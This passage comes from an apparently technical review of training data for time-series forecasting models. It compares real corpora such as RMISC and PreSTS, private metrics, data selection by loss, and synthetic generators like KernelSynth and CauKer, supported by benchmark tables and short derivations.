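The shortage has hindered scaling experiments with several variables, and it affects released models too. Liu, Aksu and colleagues removed support for covariates and for joint forecasts of several variables from Moirai 2.0 because these features brought little benefit, which they attribute to the lack of good data. Amazon's Chronos-2 instead learned the relationships between variables entirely from synthetic data, according to Laglil and colleagues.

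Sun and colleagues built RMISC, the Real-world Multivariate Time Series Corpus, to fill this gap and released it in July 2026. It combines around 200 datasets with 16 billion time steps and 142 billion values, or almost nine variables per step on average. The team gathered data from public sources whose licences allowed it. They then dealt with missing values and outliers, joined related series from separate files, and converted everything to one format. For each dataset, they recorded which variables are forecast targets and which are covariates, along with the domain, interval, original source and licence. They then checked the collection for consistency and selected a balanced version with about 15 billion points.

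They needed a balanced version because two datasets dominate the full one. WeatherBench and Behavior-1k provide 81 billion values, or 57% of the total, while Favorita and M5, the two main collections of retail sales, provide 0.4%.

About 44% of the "real-world" data in RMISC is simulated. This share includes Behavior-1k, which records robots doing household tasks in a simulator, as well as the simulated buildings and 9.5 billion values from climate models. These simulators follow physical laws, so the relationships between their variables may be more realistic than those from a random generator. But comparing RMISC with synthetic data is only partly a comparison of measured and generated values.

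### What training on RMISC changed

To see whether the new corpus helps, Sun and colleagues trained four existing model designs from scratch, each with about 70 million to 120 million parameters. Chronos-2 and GTT can relate several variables to one another, while Moirai 2.0 and TimesFM-2.5 learn from each variable separately.

Sun and colleagues used three sources of training data: 55 billion real points from single series, 150 billion synthetic points with several related variables, and RMISC. Amazon had not released the synthetic data for Chronos-2, so the team recreated it from the published method. Wen and colleagues observe that developers often describe how they generate series but rarely release the series themselves. Sun and colleagues sampled 20 million training examples from each source and trained every model design on all seven possible combinations of the sources. They then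 tested the models on GIFT-Eval and fev-bench, leaving out datasets that overlapped with the training data.

Using all three sources gave the lowest error in most tests. Real single series alone gave the worst results. Developers now commonly combine real single series with synthetic data, and adding RMISC to that combination lowered the average MASE by 4.5%, more than the roughly 3% that Dai and colleagues' formula predicts for ten times the parameters.

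The larger mixture's 4.5% gain may come from having more examples, apparently 60 million instead of 40 million, so we can't conclude from it that real data are better than synthetic data. A fairer test is to replace the synthetic data with RMISC and keep the number of examples the same.

| Design | Relates variables during training | Better addition to real single series |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | yes | synthetic |
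| GTT | yes | about equal |
| Moirai 2.0 | no | RMISC |
| TimesFM-2.5 | no | RMISC |

The two designs that ignored relationships between variables during training did better with RMISC, while the two that could learn those relationships gained no advantage from real examples of them. We would expect the opposite if RMISC's main value lay in real relationships between variables. The two designs that improved must have benefited from the individual series, perhaps because these are more varied or more lifelike than the synthetic ones.

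Two forecasts suggest that real relationships can still matter. Sun and colleagues compared a version of Chronos-2 trained only on RMISC with one trained only on synthetic data. The two were about equally accurate at forecasting electricity prices in the eastern United States, where the price closely follows the covariates. For European electricity demand, which depends on temperature and sunlight in a more complicated way, the error (MASE) was 0.213 with RMISC and 0.770 with synthetic data. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, and the synthetic version did better on average.

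### What owners of private data gain

Datadog's most obvious advantage is volume, since its internal data points outnumber those in GIFT-Eval Pretrain by about nine to one. The company can also download every open corpus, while outsiders cannot obtain its metrics. Yet Khwaja and colleagues left public data out of the basic Toto 2.0 models because the best mixtures in their search contained none. They used public data only later, in an additional version of the largest model, where it made up 45% of the mixture.

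Owners also know which of their series matter. Much of Datadog's raw data is too sparse, noisy or detailed to be useful, so the team behind the first Toto model chose metrics with the help of charts and alerts that the company's engineers had set up for their own work. A metric that an engineer set an alert on probably carries information, but someone with the same data in an unlabelled file wouldn't know which metrics had alerts.

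It is harder to establish how much private data improves accuracy. When Liu, Aksu and colleagues changed only the training data of an early version of Moirai 2.0, from GIFT-Eval Pretrain to their new corpus, its error (MASE) fell from 0.929 to 0.850. But Salesforce's internal data make up just 0.5% of that corpus, which also includes blended and synthetic series and the training portions of the benchmark's own datasets. Those training portions could explain much of the improvement.

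TimesFM-3 is evidence that a developer can build an accurate forecasting model without a large private archive. It has a lower error on GIFT-Eval than any Toto 2.0 model, and its listed real data come from an open corpus, Wikipedia page views and search statistics. Google has privileged access to the search data, but the other two sources are public.

Private data are a clearer advantage when a company forecasts its own business, since no public corpus contains data on its products, customers or machines. Private data also make a model's results harder to check. *Pythia*'s developers say they kept their benchmark's test examples out of training, but they do not disclose what the "Industrial" data contain, so nobody outside the company can check those data for related series that cover the test period.

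## How much of the existing data is useful for training?

Much of the data in a large time series corpus is redundant, because consecutive readings from one sensor are usually similar, as are those from neighbouring sensors. In one experiment, developers discarded 60% of their training examples at random, and the forecasts became only 1% to 5% worse. Choosing carefully which examples to discard can improve forecasts, but the gains so far are small, and developers still choose data mostly by trial and error.

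### Why a million points can be worth 5,000

Suppose each value in a series is 0.99 times the previous one plus fresh noise, so that successive values have a correlation of 0.99. If one value is above the long-run mean, the next few dozen probably will be too, so they add little information about where the mean lies. In a long series of this kind with correlation φ, the average of n values is only as accurate as the average of

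n × (1 − φ) / (1 + φ)

independent values. For a million values and φ = 0.99, that is 1,000,000 × 0.01 / 1.99, or about 5,000.

This figure applies only to estimating the mean. The same million values are much more informative about φ, which a model needs to forecast the next value. The standard error of an estimate of φ is roughly √((1 − φ²) / n), which is 0.00014 for a million values and 0.002 for 5,000. Therefore, no single factor converts the number of time points in a corpus into an amount of information.

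Neighbouring sensors cause a similar problem. If every pair among k sensors has correlation ρ, their readings at one moment give as much information about a shared mean as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent readings. With ρ = 0.9, a hundred sensors give as much information as 1.11 independent ones, and a million sensors give hardly any more.

Weather archives have both kinds of repetition. Woo and colleagues took climate data for LOTSA on a worldwide grid of 64 by 128 points. These data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. PreSTS, the corpus behind *Kairos*, reuses them and lists 11 million year-long series, or 1,350 for each grid point, covering different variables and years. Yao and colleagues found the climate data so similar from year to year that they kept only two years. Edwards and colleagues kept a random third of the grid points for sea temperatures and a quarter for other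 weather data. For the daily sea temperatures, they also chose eight years spaced about five years apart.

### What two corpora contain

The table compares the real data in PreSTS with the corpus that Yao and colleagues balanced by domain.

| Domain | PreSTS, real data | Balanced corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Climate and nature | 92% | 28% |
| Energy | 5.4% | 28% |
| Transport | 1.6% | 29% |
| Cloud computing | 0.7% | 13% |
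| Web traffic | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Sales | 0.07% | 0.8% |
| Health | 0.0006% | 1.4% |
| Economics and finance | 0.0003% | none |

Three weather and climate archives supply 284 billion of the roughly 309 billion real points in PreSTS, while economics and finance together supply about one million. Yao and colleagues balanced their corpus by cutting the largest domains to about the size of transport, which has 4.8 billion points, but this could not add data to the small domains. Over 60% of their health data are brain recordings, which, like those in RMISC, help little in forecasting hospital admissions.

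Even when a domain supplies a large share of the training points, a model may not forecast it well. Moirai 2.0 ranks among the ten best models in most domains of GIFT-Eval, but not in nature. Liu and colleagues suggest that its training data may contain too few natural series. Yet most of its real data come from LOTSA, where climate makes up nearly 90% of the points when each variable is counted separately. If the training data are to blame, the natural series probably lacked variety or were sampled too rarely during training, rather than having too few data points.

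### Adding data without losing variety

Edwards and colleagues shrank their corpus to measure how error falls with more data. They found a power law only when each source kept its share of the total, and no clear relationship otherwise. To keep these shares, they used a random stretch of each long series. If the stretch would have been shorter than the model's input of 256 values, they randomly kept the whole series or dropped it.

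Their exponent for data therefore describes a corpus that grows evenly in all its parts. Real corpora rarely grow this way, since one more weather archive can add tens of billions of points to a single domain. The experiment also doesn't show how much a new kind of source would help, because even the smaller versions drew on the same mix of sources. Edwards and colleagues point out that the field has no robust way to measure diversity. Until it has one, a developer cannot tell how much of an improvement came from more data and how much from more varied data.

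### Favouring predictable series

Yao and colleagues kept only series whose signal was at least 100 times as strong as the noise (a ratio of 20 decibels). They used a filter to extract the slow movements of each series as the signal, and counted everything else as noise. This test measures smoothness more than predictability. A share price that wanders at random can pass because most of its movement is slow, even though nobody can forecast its next change. A series from a machine that switches on and off every few readings might fail, even if the machine follows a fixed schedule.

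*Kairos* describes a gentler method that keeps noisy data but uses it less often. The team sorted whole datasets into five tiers and drew training examples more often from the more predictable tiers. Datasets in the first tier have clear cycles and trends with little noise, those in the second have similar patterns with much noise, and those in the third have faint trends and considerable noise. The team divided the remaining datasets between the last two tiers by their size and the regularity of their patterns.

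To separate the effect of the corpus from that of the model, the team trained two model designs on PreSTS and on the older Chronos corpus separately. The table shows their MASE on GIFT-Eval, relative to the seasonal naive forecast.

| Model | Parameters | Chronos corpus | PreSTS | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-Bolt | 205 million | 0.808 | 0.781 | −3.3% |
| Kairos | 53 million | 0.761 | 0.738 | −3.0% |

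According to Dai and colleagues' formula, a similar gain would take about ten times as many parameters. The Chronos-Bolt result on the older corpus equals the released model's official score, so that model may have been trained with different settings from the PreSTS version. But the released model's training data overlap with GIFT-Eval's test data, which should have improved the older corpus's result.

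The tiers account for less than half of the gain. When the team trained Kairos on PreSTS without favouring the predictable tiers, its error rose from 0.738 to 0.748. When they also removed the synthetic series, it rose to 0.755. These differences are small but probably not due to chance, because the error of a smaller Kairos model varied by only about 0.001 across three training runs.

### Dropping the easiest and hardest examples

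Sorting whole datasets ignores differences within them. In *Loss-Guided Pretraining Data Selection for Time-Series Foundation Models*, Li, Song and Wang (2026) instead score each training example, which is a stretch of past values and the future values to be forecast. The score is an already trained model's loss on that example. Within each dataset, they rank the examples by loss and keep the middle. To keep 80%, for instance, they drop the tenth with the lowest loss and the tenth with the highest.

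The reason for dropping both ends comes from how one training step changes the model. After a small step based on a single example,

change in the average loss ≈ −η × (g · ḡ)

where η is the learning rate, g is the gradient (the direction and size of the adjustment) for this example, and ḡ is the average gradient over all examples. If the model already forecasts an example almost perfectly, g is close to zero and the step teaches it almost nothing. If a flat series suddenly jumps without warning, g is large. But it may point in a different direction from ḡ, because nothing in the input could have revealed the jump.

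Li and colleagues trained three designs from scratch on data from more than 100 sources. For each design, they used the same number of training steps however many examples they kept. They also trained each design on random selections of the same size. The table shows relative MASE on 91 GIFT-Eval tasks that did not overlap with the training data.

| Examples kept | Chronos-Bolt, selected | Chronos-Bolt, random | Moirai, selected | Moirai, random | TimesFM 2.5, selected | TimesFM 2.5, random |
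|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.796 | 0.796 | 1.017 | 1.017 | 0.813 | 0.813 |
| 80% | 0.777 | 0.799 | 1.005 | 1.022 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| 60% | 0.801 | 0.806 | 1.031 | 1.061 | 0.823 | 0.840 |
| 40% | 0.803 | 0.836 | 1.050 | 1.026 | 0.821 | 0.833 |

Training on a selected 80% of the examples gave results 1.1% to 2.4% better than training on the full data. With 60% or 40%, all three designs did worse than with the full data, and at 40% Moirai did better with randomly chosen examples than with the selected ones.

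Some of these differences must be due to chance. For example, Moirai's error was 3.4% higher with a random 60% of the examples than with a random 40%, although more data of the same kind should not hurt. That gap is larger than any of the gains from selection. The result at 80% is still fairly credible, because both MASE and CRPS improved for all three designs.

The random selections show that much of the data is redundant, because neighbouring examples overlap. When the data were cut to 40%, CRPS rose by 1.4% for Moirai, 2.7% for TimesFM and 3.8% for Chronos-Bolt. The exponent that Edwards and colleagues found for CRPS, 0.027, implies a rise of 2.5%. The agreement may be partly luck, since the models and test data differ, but both results suggest that adding more ordinary data improves forecasts only slightly.

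Li and colleagues also found that ranking all examples together gave worse forecasts than ranking them within each dataset, probably because it removes most of any dataset that is unusually easy or noisy. This is further evidence that variety matters.

Which examples are worth keeping also depends on the model's design. Small and large versions of Chronos-Bolt ranked the examples almost identically, with correlations of about 0.98, so a small model can be used to select data for a larger one with less compute. But the rankings from TimesFM and a small Moirai model had a correlation of only 0.25, and Moirai did no better with data selected using TimesFM than with a random selection. The two models use different losses, which may be why different examples are difficult for them.

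### Toto 2.0's search for the best mixture

Khwaja and colleagues left public data out of Toto 2.0's pretraining based on an automated search, which varied the shares of five sources and could set any of them to zero. The search limited the smaller sources to avoid repeating their data too much. Each trial trained the small 10-million-parameter model for 30,000 steps, or about 250 billion time points.

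The result is surprising because the team compared the mixtures on GIFT-Eval, which consists largely of public datasets, and other public data should resemble it more than server metrics or synthetic series do. The team fine-tuned the largest model for another 10,000 steps on a very different mixture.

| Source | Pretraining, all sizes | Fine-tuning, 2.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Datadog metrics, every 10 seconds | 20% | 2.5% |
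| Datadog metrics, every minute | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Datadog metrics, every 5 minutes or more | 15% | 25% |
| Synthetic series | 57.5% | 10% |
| Public collections | none | 45% |
| Training part of GIFT-Eval | none | 15% |

Khwaja and colleagues admit that these results are not intuitive and that they found them by experiment, without a principle to explain them. Pretraining on synthetic series and server metrics may teach a model a wide range of patterns, while fine-tuning on public data may teach it which patterns are common in energy, sales or weather. The order may also matter, because the model sees the public data last and does not then train on trillions of other points.

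The make-up of the public data is another possible reason. If the search treated the public collections as a single source, it could change their total share but not the balance within them. Their usefulness would then depend on how often training sampled the repetitive weather data. A better-balanced public collection might have been included in the mixture. Chance may also have affected the result, since a short training run can't reliably distinguish between mixtures that are almost equally good.

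The model's size could also explain the result. A model with 10 million parameters can learn only so many of the peculiarities of real datasets, so it may do best with general patterns. A model 250 times larger might learn both. If so, the mixture that won the search is not the best one for the largest model, and Toto 2.0 would have gained more from size with a different mixture. Khwaja and colleagues used a method that carries the learning rate over from small to large networks, but it doesn't guarantee that the best data mixture carries over too.

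The length of training may matter too. The trials covered only 5% of the 5.04 trillion points on which the larger models trained, and a source that helps early in training may help little later. The similar rankings from small and large versions of Chronos-Bolt are mildly reassuring, but they show only that both find the same examples difficult, not that both benefit from the same mixture. The fine-tuning result doesn't resolve this either, because model size, training stage and data all changed together. Training the 313-million-parameter model on a few of the best mixtures, with and without public data, would test this directly.

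### Can collecting more data give full coverage?

*There is No "apple" in Timeseries* claims that collecting everything works for text and images but not for time series. It cites the hypothesis that networks trained on text and networks trained on images develop increasingly similar internal representations, which could happen only if both kinds of data capture much of the same reality. People record time series, by contrast, to capture what words and pictures cannot, such as the exact flow of traffic through a junction. A corpus assembled from whatever is available therefore has gaps, and limiting each dataset's share, as the developers of Moirai did, doesn't fill them.

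The paper proposes designing a corpus around invariances, which are changes to a series that leave its meaning the same. These differ between kinds of series. Turning a sound recording's waveform upside down makes no audible difference, the recording's volume is usually irrelevant, and a slower heartbeat is still a heartbeat. But an upside-down heart trace suggests that someone has swapped the electrodes, a doubling of electricity demand matters, and a seasonal temperature cycle cannot shift by three months. A model trained mainly on one kind of series may therefore learn to ignore changes that matter in another. The paper suggests listing the basic changes, such as shifting, stretching, rescaling and reversing, and then collecting or generating data that cover them systematically.

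The paper offers no experiments. A model could forecast apple sales without training on apple sales data if they rise and fall like the sales of other products. Toto 2.0 supports this view, since its base models forecast energy, sales and weather data well without training on public data from those fields. More than half of the training mixture was synthetic, so the result also supports the proposal to design data deliberately.

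Models have also improved steadily despite incomplete coverage. Yao and colleagues found that training on more data from the same 39 datasets reduced the error on datasets the models had never seen. But most of those test datasets came from familiar fields such as energy, weather, transport and economics, and the gains varied with how closely the test data resembled the training data. A scaling law fitted to such tests can't predict the error on a kind of series that neither the training data nor the tests include.

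### Does filtering make models look better than they are?

Filtering can make a model look better than it is if the same filter also cleans the test data. Suppose a larger network reduces the avoidable part of the squared error from 4 to 3. If unpredictable noise adds 1, the total error falls from 5 to 4, or by 20%. If noise adds 10, the total falls from 14 to 13, or by 7%. A test on clean series therefore shows a lower error and a larger percentage gain from size than a test on noisy series.

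Yao and colleagues took their in-distribution test data from the filtered corpus, so the filtering affects those results too. By their measurements, the signal in the training data was about 350 times as strong as the noise on average, compared with about 95 times in the two outside test collections. Some of the higher error on new datasets may therefore come from noise rather than unfamiliarity. They also removed every series with missing values, which are common in practice.

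The gains in *Kairos* and in Li and colleagues' work don't have this problem, since both teams filtered or reweighted only the training data and then tested on GIFT-Eval. A different risk is that training on tidy data, with few sudden jumps, may make a model's forecast ranges too narrow, which the average error of its point forecasts would not reveal. Dropping the hardest tenth of the examples did not cause this harm, as CRPS improved for all three designs. But when Li and colleagues kept only the middle 40%, Moirai's CRPS was worse than with a random selection of the same size (0.749 compared with 0.708). TimesFM and Chronos-Bolt still did slightly better with the selected data, so the risk may depend on how a model represents uncertainty.

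## Can synthetic series replace the missing data?

Synthetic series can replace much of the real data in pretraining, although using both still gives the best results. A program can generate any number of series, but only with the kinds of pattern its author built into it, so the data is limited in variety but not in amount. Even so, models trained entirely on synthetic series now forecast real series better than many models trained on real data.

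### How the main generators work

KernelSynth, which Amazon's researchers introduced with the first Chronos model, draws series from Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process treats all the values of a series as a single draw from a joint normal distribution. The kernel, a formula for the covariance between the values at any two times, determines what the series looks like.

| Kernel | Covariance between times t and t′ | Typical series |
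|---|---|---|
| Smooth | exp(−(t − t′)² / 2ℓ²) | wanders slowly, and more slowly for larger ℓ |
| Periodic | exp(−2 sin²(π(t − t′) / p) / ℓ²) | repeats the same shape every p steps |
| Linear | t × t′ | a straight line with a random slope |
| White noise | 1 if t = t′, otherwise 0 | unrelated values |

The program picks a few kernels at random, adds or multiplies them, and draws a series from the result. Adding two kernels has the same effect as adding two independent series. Multiplying a periodic kernel by a smooth one gives a cycle whose shape gradually changes. *Mix, Don't Pick* (Nagpal, Sanyal and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that combines one to five kernels from a bank of 41 and, half the time, adds a curve such as a straight line or a sine wave.

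*CauKer* (Xie, Feofanov and colleagues, 2025) generates synthetic series to train models that classify series. It too starts with several series drawn from Gaussian processes, some with trends or sudden spikes. It then builds a random network of causes and effects without loops. Each further series is a weighted sum of its causes, passed through a function that may, for example, cut off negative values or wrap large ones around.

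The table shows a short series made by hand from two draws, one from a periodic kernel with a period of four steps and one from a linear kernel. The CauKer version adds the two draws, subtracts 0.5 and replaces negative results with zero.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic draw | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Linear draw | 0 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1.05 |
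| KernelSynth series | 0 | 1.15 | 0.3 | −0.55 | 0.6 | 1.75 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| CauKer series | 0 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.25 | 0.4 | 0 |

If each step is a quarter, the KernelSynth series has a yearly cycle and a rising trend. The CauKer series looks more like sun cream sales, which fall to zero out of season and grow each year.

TSMixup, the method used to generate part of the Moirai 2.0 corpus, needs existing series because it blends them, using random weights that sum to 1. For example, a blend of 70% electricity demand and 30% bicycle rentals keeps the cycles of both.

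Moroshan, Siems and colleagues (2025), in *TempoPFN*, combined ten generators, including KernelSynth and CauKer, to train a forecasting model without any real data. Others produce steps, spikes, sawtooth waves and signals borrowed from audio synthesis. The most elaborate generator pulls a series towards a mean that can change. In a simplified form,

next value = y + θ(μ − y) + σ × noise

where y is the current value, μ the mean, θ the strength of the pull and σ the size of the noise. With θ = 0.5, μ = 10 and no noise, a series starting at 0 continues with 5, 7.5 and 8.75. If μ then drops to 2, the next values are 5.4 and 3.7, which produces a break. All three settings can jump between two regimes and drift over time. The generator can also replace the independent noise with noise whose effects persist for a long time, to imitate long-range dependence.

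The team then altered many of the series by reversing the time order of some, adding weekend dips, cutting off high values as a faulty sensor might, and blending up to ten series with a version of TSMixup.

### Learning to forecast from a prior

TempoPFN is a prior-fitted network, a type of model that learns to make approximate Bayesian forecasts. A Bayesian forecaster starts with a prior, which says how likely each possible process is before any data arrive. After seeing the past of a series, the forecaster weights each process by how well it explains that past:

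p(future | past) = sum over processes of p(future | past, process) × p(process | past)

Computing this sum for every new series would usually take too long, so a prior-fitted network learns to approximate the answer. In each training step, a program draws a process from the prior, generates a series from it and hides the end. The network predicts the hidden part and adjusts its weights. Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Timestral* that if training minimises the negative log-likelihood, the best possible prediction is exactly the Bayesian forecast. With a quantile loss, the best possible prediction is the quantiles of that forecast.

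The mixture of training series therefore acts as the prior. The earlier example had two equally likely rules, with multipliers of 0.3 and −0.3, so the best forecast from a latest value of 2 was 0. If 80% of the training series follow the positive rule, the best forecast becomes 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36.

Models trained on real data also fit this description, since a real series is a draw from an unknown process. Petralia and colleagues point out that a prior with too much randomness makes a model's forecast ranges too wide, even for regular series, while one with too little makes the model overconfident.

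### How accurate synthetic-only models are

At the time, TempoPFN did better on GIFT-Eval than most models trained on real data. After trying a different network design, Moroshan and colleagues concluded that TempoPFN's accuracy came mainly from the synthetic data.

TabPFN, a prior-fitted network for tables, also forecasts well, although its developers trained it on artificial tables. A program first turns each time point into a row, with columns such as the hour and the day of the week, and TabPFN then fills in the missing values for future rows. Xie and colleagues describe it as the exception on a forecasting leaderboard otherwise dominated by models trained on real data.

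Newer models have improved on both. Chronos-2 has a version trained without real data, which, according to Petralia and colleagues, is only slightly worse than the full model. In *TAFSUT*, Si Salem, Doroch and colleagues (2026) trained a 103-million-parameter model on series from a generator with 24 components. The components can, for example, repeat a daily demand pattern, suppress it on days when a business is closed, and cap the recorded values. When both models had the same maximum input length, the TAFSUT model's MASE was 2.65% lower than the synthetic-only Chronos-2's on GIFT-Eval and 1.53% lower on fev-bench. It also beat TempoPFN and the forecasting version of TabPFN.

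Further training on a mixture of real and synthetic data brought TAFSUT to a MASE of 0.669 and a CRPS of 0.461 on GIFT-Eval. Its CRPS is between those of TimesFM-3.0 (0.456) and the largest Toto 2.0 model (0.476).

The French company Mistral followed a similar sequence for its Timestral models, which lead several benchmarks. It first pretrained them only on synthetic series, with inputs of 8,192 values, then ran a much shorter second stage on real and synthetic data, with inputs of 32,768 values. Petralia and colleagues give no scores for the models before the second stage, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy came from synthetic data.

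In a smaller experiment, Xie and colleagues trained four sizes of the original Chronos design on 0.5 billion synthetic points from CauKer. There was no statistically significant difference in accuracy between these models and the released ones, which were trained on a corpus of 84 billion points. This doesn't prove that the models are equally good, but it would be surprising if 168 times as much data had given the released models a large advantage. The result fits the evidence that much of the real data is redundant.

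### Learning relationships between variables

Generators can also make up for the shortage of public series with covariates, and Chronos-2 learned how one variable affects another from synthetic data alone. Each of its blocks has two kinds of attention, according to Laglil and colleagues. Time attention combines information from different patches of one series, while group attention combines patches from the same moment across related series, such as a shop's sales and its promotions.

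To produce training examples in which one series affects another, a program generates separate series and then links them. It might treat one as the temperature and another as electricity demand, and lower demand whenever the temperature was high three hours earlier. The network learns to use a weather forecast if the program shows it the future temperature, and has to rely on past temperatures if the program hides it. TAFSUT's generator has eight kinds of relationship, including delayed effects and events that switch another series on or off. It also adds irrelevant variables so that the network learns to ignore them.

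Chronos-2's training on such examples carries over to real data. Si Salem and colleagues ran the model on 42 fev-bench tasks with covariates. Its MASE was 1.207 when it used only the past values of the target series and 1.070, or 11% lower, when it also used the covariates. This shows that artificial relationships are useful for training, but not that they are better than real ones.

### Eleven generators, two network designs

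Nagpal and colleagues tested whether the choice of generator matters by producing a million series of 1,024 values with each of eleven generators. They trained two small models from scratch on each set, one with the design of Moirai (13.8 million parameters) and one with that of Chronos (20 million). They also trained the same two designs on an equal mixture of the eleven sets and, separately, on a million stretches of real data from GIFT-Eval's pretraining collection. Every model trained for 50,000 steps. The table shows CRPS on GIFT-Eval relative to the seasonal naive forecast.

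| Training data | What the series look like | Moirai | Chronos |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSynth | combinations of cycles, trends and smooth curves | 0.734 | 0.936 |
| ETS | a level, trend and season that adjust after each error | 0.820 | 1.976 |
| Waveform | sawtooth, square and triangle waves | 0.870 | 1.328 |
| SDE | values pulled towards a mean that switches | 0.910 | 0.981 |
| StepFunction | flat stretches with jumps | 0.958 | 1.048 |
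| TSI | trend, season and irregular movements | 0.969 | 1.195 |
| ARIMA | weighted sums of past values and shocks | 0.988 | 1.128 |
| fBm | random movements with long-range dependence | 1.036 | 1.681 |
| GARCH | calm and volatile periods | 1.055 | 1.108 |
| Chaotic | two chaotic physical systems | 1.154 | 1.842 |
| TimeSynth | waves and autoregressive signals with noise | 1.194 | 1.153 |
| Equal mixture of all eleven | | 0.735 | 0.906 |
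| Real data | | 0.814 | 0.791 |

The worst generator gave 1.6 times the error of the best for Moirai and 2.1 times for Chronos. KernelSynth was best for both models, but ETS was second for Moirai and last for Chronos. One possible reason is that Chronos divides a series by the average absolute value of its points and sorts the results into fixed bins. Many ETS series stay close to a level between 10 and 50, so their small movements may fall into only a few bins.

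The mixture was as good as KernelSynth for Moirai. For Chronos, it was clearly better on MASE (1.171 against 1.290), but its advantage on CRPS could be due to chance. Mixing generators therefore removes the need to find the best one for each model design. The ranking of generators comes from a single training run per generator, so small differences in it mean little.

### Mixing real and synthetic data

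Next, the team replaced part of the real data with synthetic series from the mixture of generators, keeping the total at a million series. These CRPS values are averages over three training runs.

| Real share | Synthetic share | Moirai | Chronos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.830 | 0.779 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.685 | 0.794 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.710 | 0.772 |
| 25% | 75% | 0.775 | 0.780 |
| 0% | 100% | 0.733 | 0.899 |

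Moirai did best with 75% real data, and its error was 17.5% lower than with real data alone. Chronos had its lowest error with equal shares of real and synthetic data. The difference from real data alone was too small to rule out chance, although its MASE improved by 3.1%. Moirai also did worse with 25% real data than with none, which is hard to explain. All three runs used the same sample of series, so an unlucky sample could be the cause.

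The results by field show where synthetic data help. The next table gives MASE for short forecast horizons, relative to the seasonal naive forecast.

| Field | Share of real data | Moirai, real | Moirai, synthetic | Moirai, half each | Chronos, real | Chronos, synthetic | Chronos, half each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 57.6% | 1.16 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 1.14 | 1.13 | 0.99 |
| Transport | 17.9% | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
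| Climate and nature | 15.9% | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Web and cloud computing | 6.5% | 1.17 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Economics and finance | 1.0% | 1.51 | 1.24 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Sales | 1.0% | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Health | 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

Moirai and Chronos both had lower errors when trained on synthetic data alone than on real data alone in health and in economics and finance, two of the fields with the least public data. In health, the error was 23% lower for Moirai and 13% lower for Chronos. The real corpus contained nothing slower than weekly readings, because the team excluded datasets whose series averaged fewer than 1,024 values. Many economic and health series are monthly or slower. A generated series has no fixed interval, so the same pattern can represent hourly or quarterly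 data.

Real data were better for sales, which were just as rare in the corpus, so scarcity doesn't explain everything. Real data also mattered more for Chronos at long horizons. In transport, its MASE was 0.80 with real data and 1.21 with synthetic data.

These models were small and briefly trained, and most had a higher MASE than the seasonal naive forecast. The small Moirai 2.0 model, by comparison, has a MASE of 0.728. A larger or longer-trained model might need a different mixture. Zhou and colleagues trained their EIDOS model on equal shares of real and synthetic data, with CauKer as the only generator.

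### Does more synthetic data keep lowering the error?

More samples from a generator help a network learn that generator's prior, but they don't make the prior more realistic. Suppose a network has learned the prior perfectly. Its average negative log-likelihood on real series is then

average of −ln p + average of ln(p / q)

where p is the probability that the real process gave to what happened, and q is the probability that the network gave it. The first average is the irreducible error. The second is the cost of the wrong prior, and no further samples can reduce it. In theory, then, the curve must flatten, and the question is how soon.

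The size of this extra error depends on what is wrong with the prior. If the generator produces both rules in the earlier example but in the wrong proportions, a forecaster can tell from a long enough input which rule applies, and the extra error almost disappears. If the generator contains only the multiplier 0.3 and the real series follows −0.3, a longer input doesn't help, even for an ideal forecaster under that prior. Its average squared error is 0.91 + 0.6² = 1.27, while always forecasting 0 gives 1.00.

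Xie and colleagues measured how results change with the amount of synthetic data in classification rather than forecasting. They trained two networks, Mantis and MOMENT, on synthetic CauKer series and then kept the networks fixed. A simple classifier used the networks' outputs to sort real series from 128 datasets into categories.

| CauKer series | Mantis (8 million parameters), correct | MOMENT (77 million parameters), correct |
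|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 76.91% | – |
| 100,000 | 78.55% | 74.24% |
| 1 million | 78.91% | 75.21% |
| 10 million | 79.09% | 77.49% |

Xie and colleagues call this a clear scaling law, but Mantis improved much less with each tenfold increase in training series. Its error rate fell by 7%, then 1.7%, then 0.9%. MOMENT's error rate fell by 4% and then by 9%, so this larger network was still improving at 10 million series. Larger versions of both networks usually did better, although Mantis levelled off beyond about 28 million parameters. Real classification data scaled no better than synthetic data, with Mantis's accuracy dropping from 76.3% after training on 3.7 million real series to 71.9% after training on 12.7 million.

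For forecasting, Nagpal and colleagues' study offers indirect evidence. Moirai did as well with a mixture containing only about 91,000 KernelSynth series as it did with a million KernelSynth series. Replacing the other 909,000 with series from ten generators that had each done worse on their own therefore didn't hurt its performance. Every corpus in the study had one million series, so the results don't show what would happen with a hundred million from the full mixture.

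TAFSUT's experiments suggest that improvements on synthetic series carry over only partly to real ones. When Si Salem and colleagues halved the patch length from 32 to 16 values, the error fell by about 6% on new synthetic series, but by only 0.9% to 1.7% on real series.

Adding new kinds of pattern can lower the error floor, but the gains may shrink once a generator is already varied. Si Salem and colleagues trained the same network on eleven versions of their generator, with different shares of each process and different amounts of recording error. Relative to training on a reference version, MASE changed by −0.1% to +1.3% on GIFT-Eval series and by −0.5% to +0.6% on fev-bench series. A different version did best on each benchmark.

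Developers also need real data to find out which patterns a generator lacks. Si Salem and colleagues compared their design choices on up to 32,768 forecast windows from each benchmark. Their synthetic-only model never trained on those windows, but their design choices may suit these two benchmarks better than other data. In a field with almost no public series, developers can't make this comparison, so they can generate unlimited training data without knowing whether it resembles the series the model will have to forecast.

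## How much of the remaining error could any model remove?

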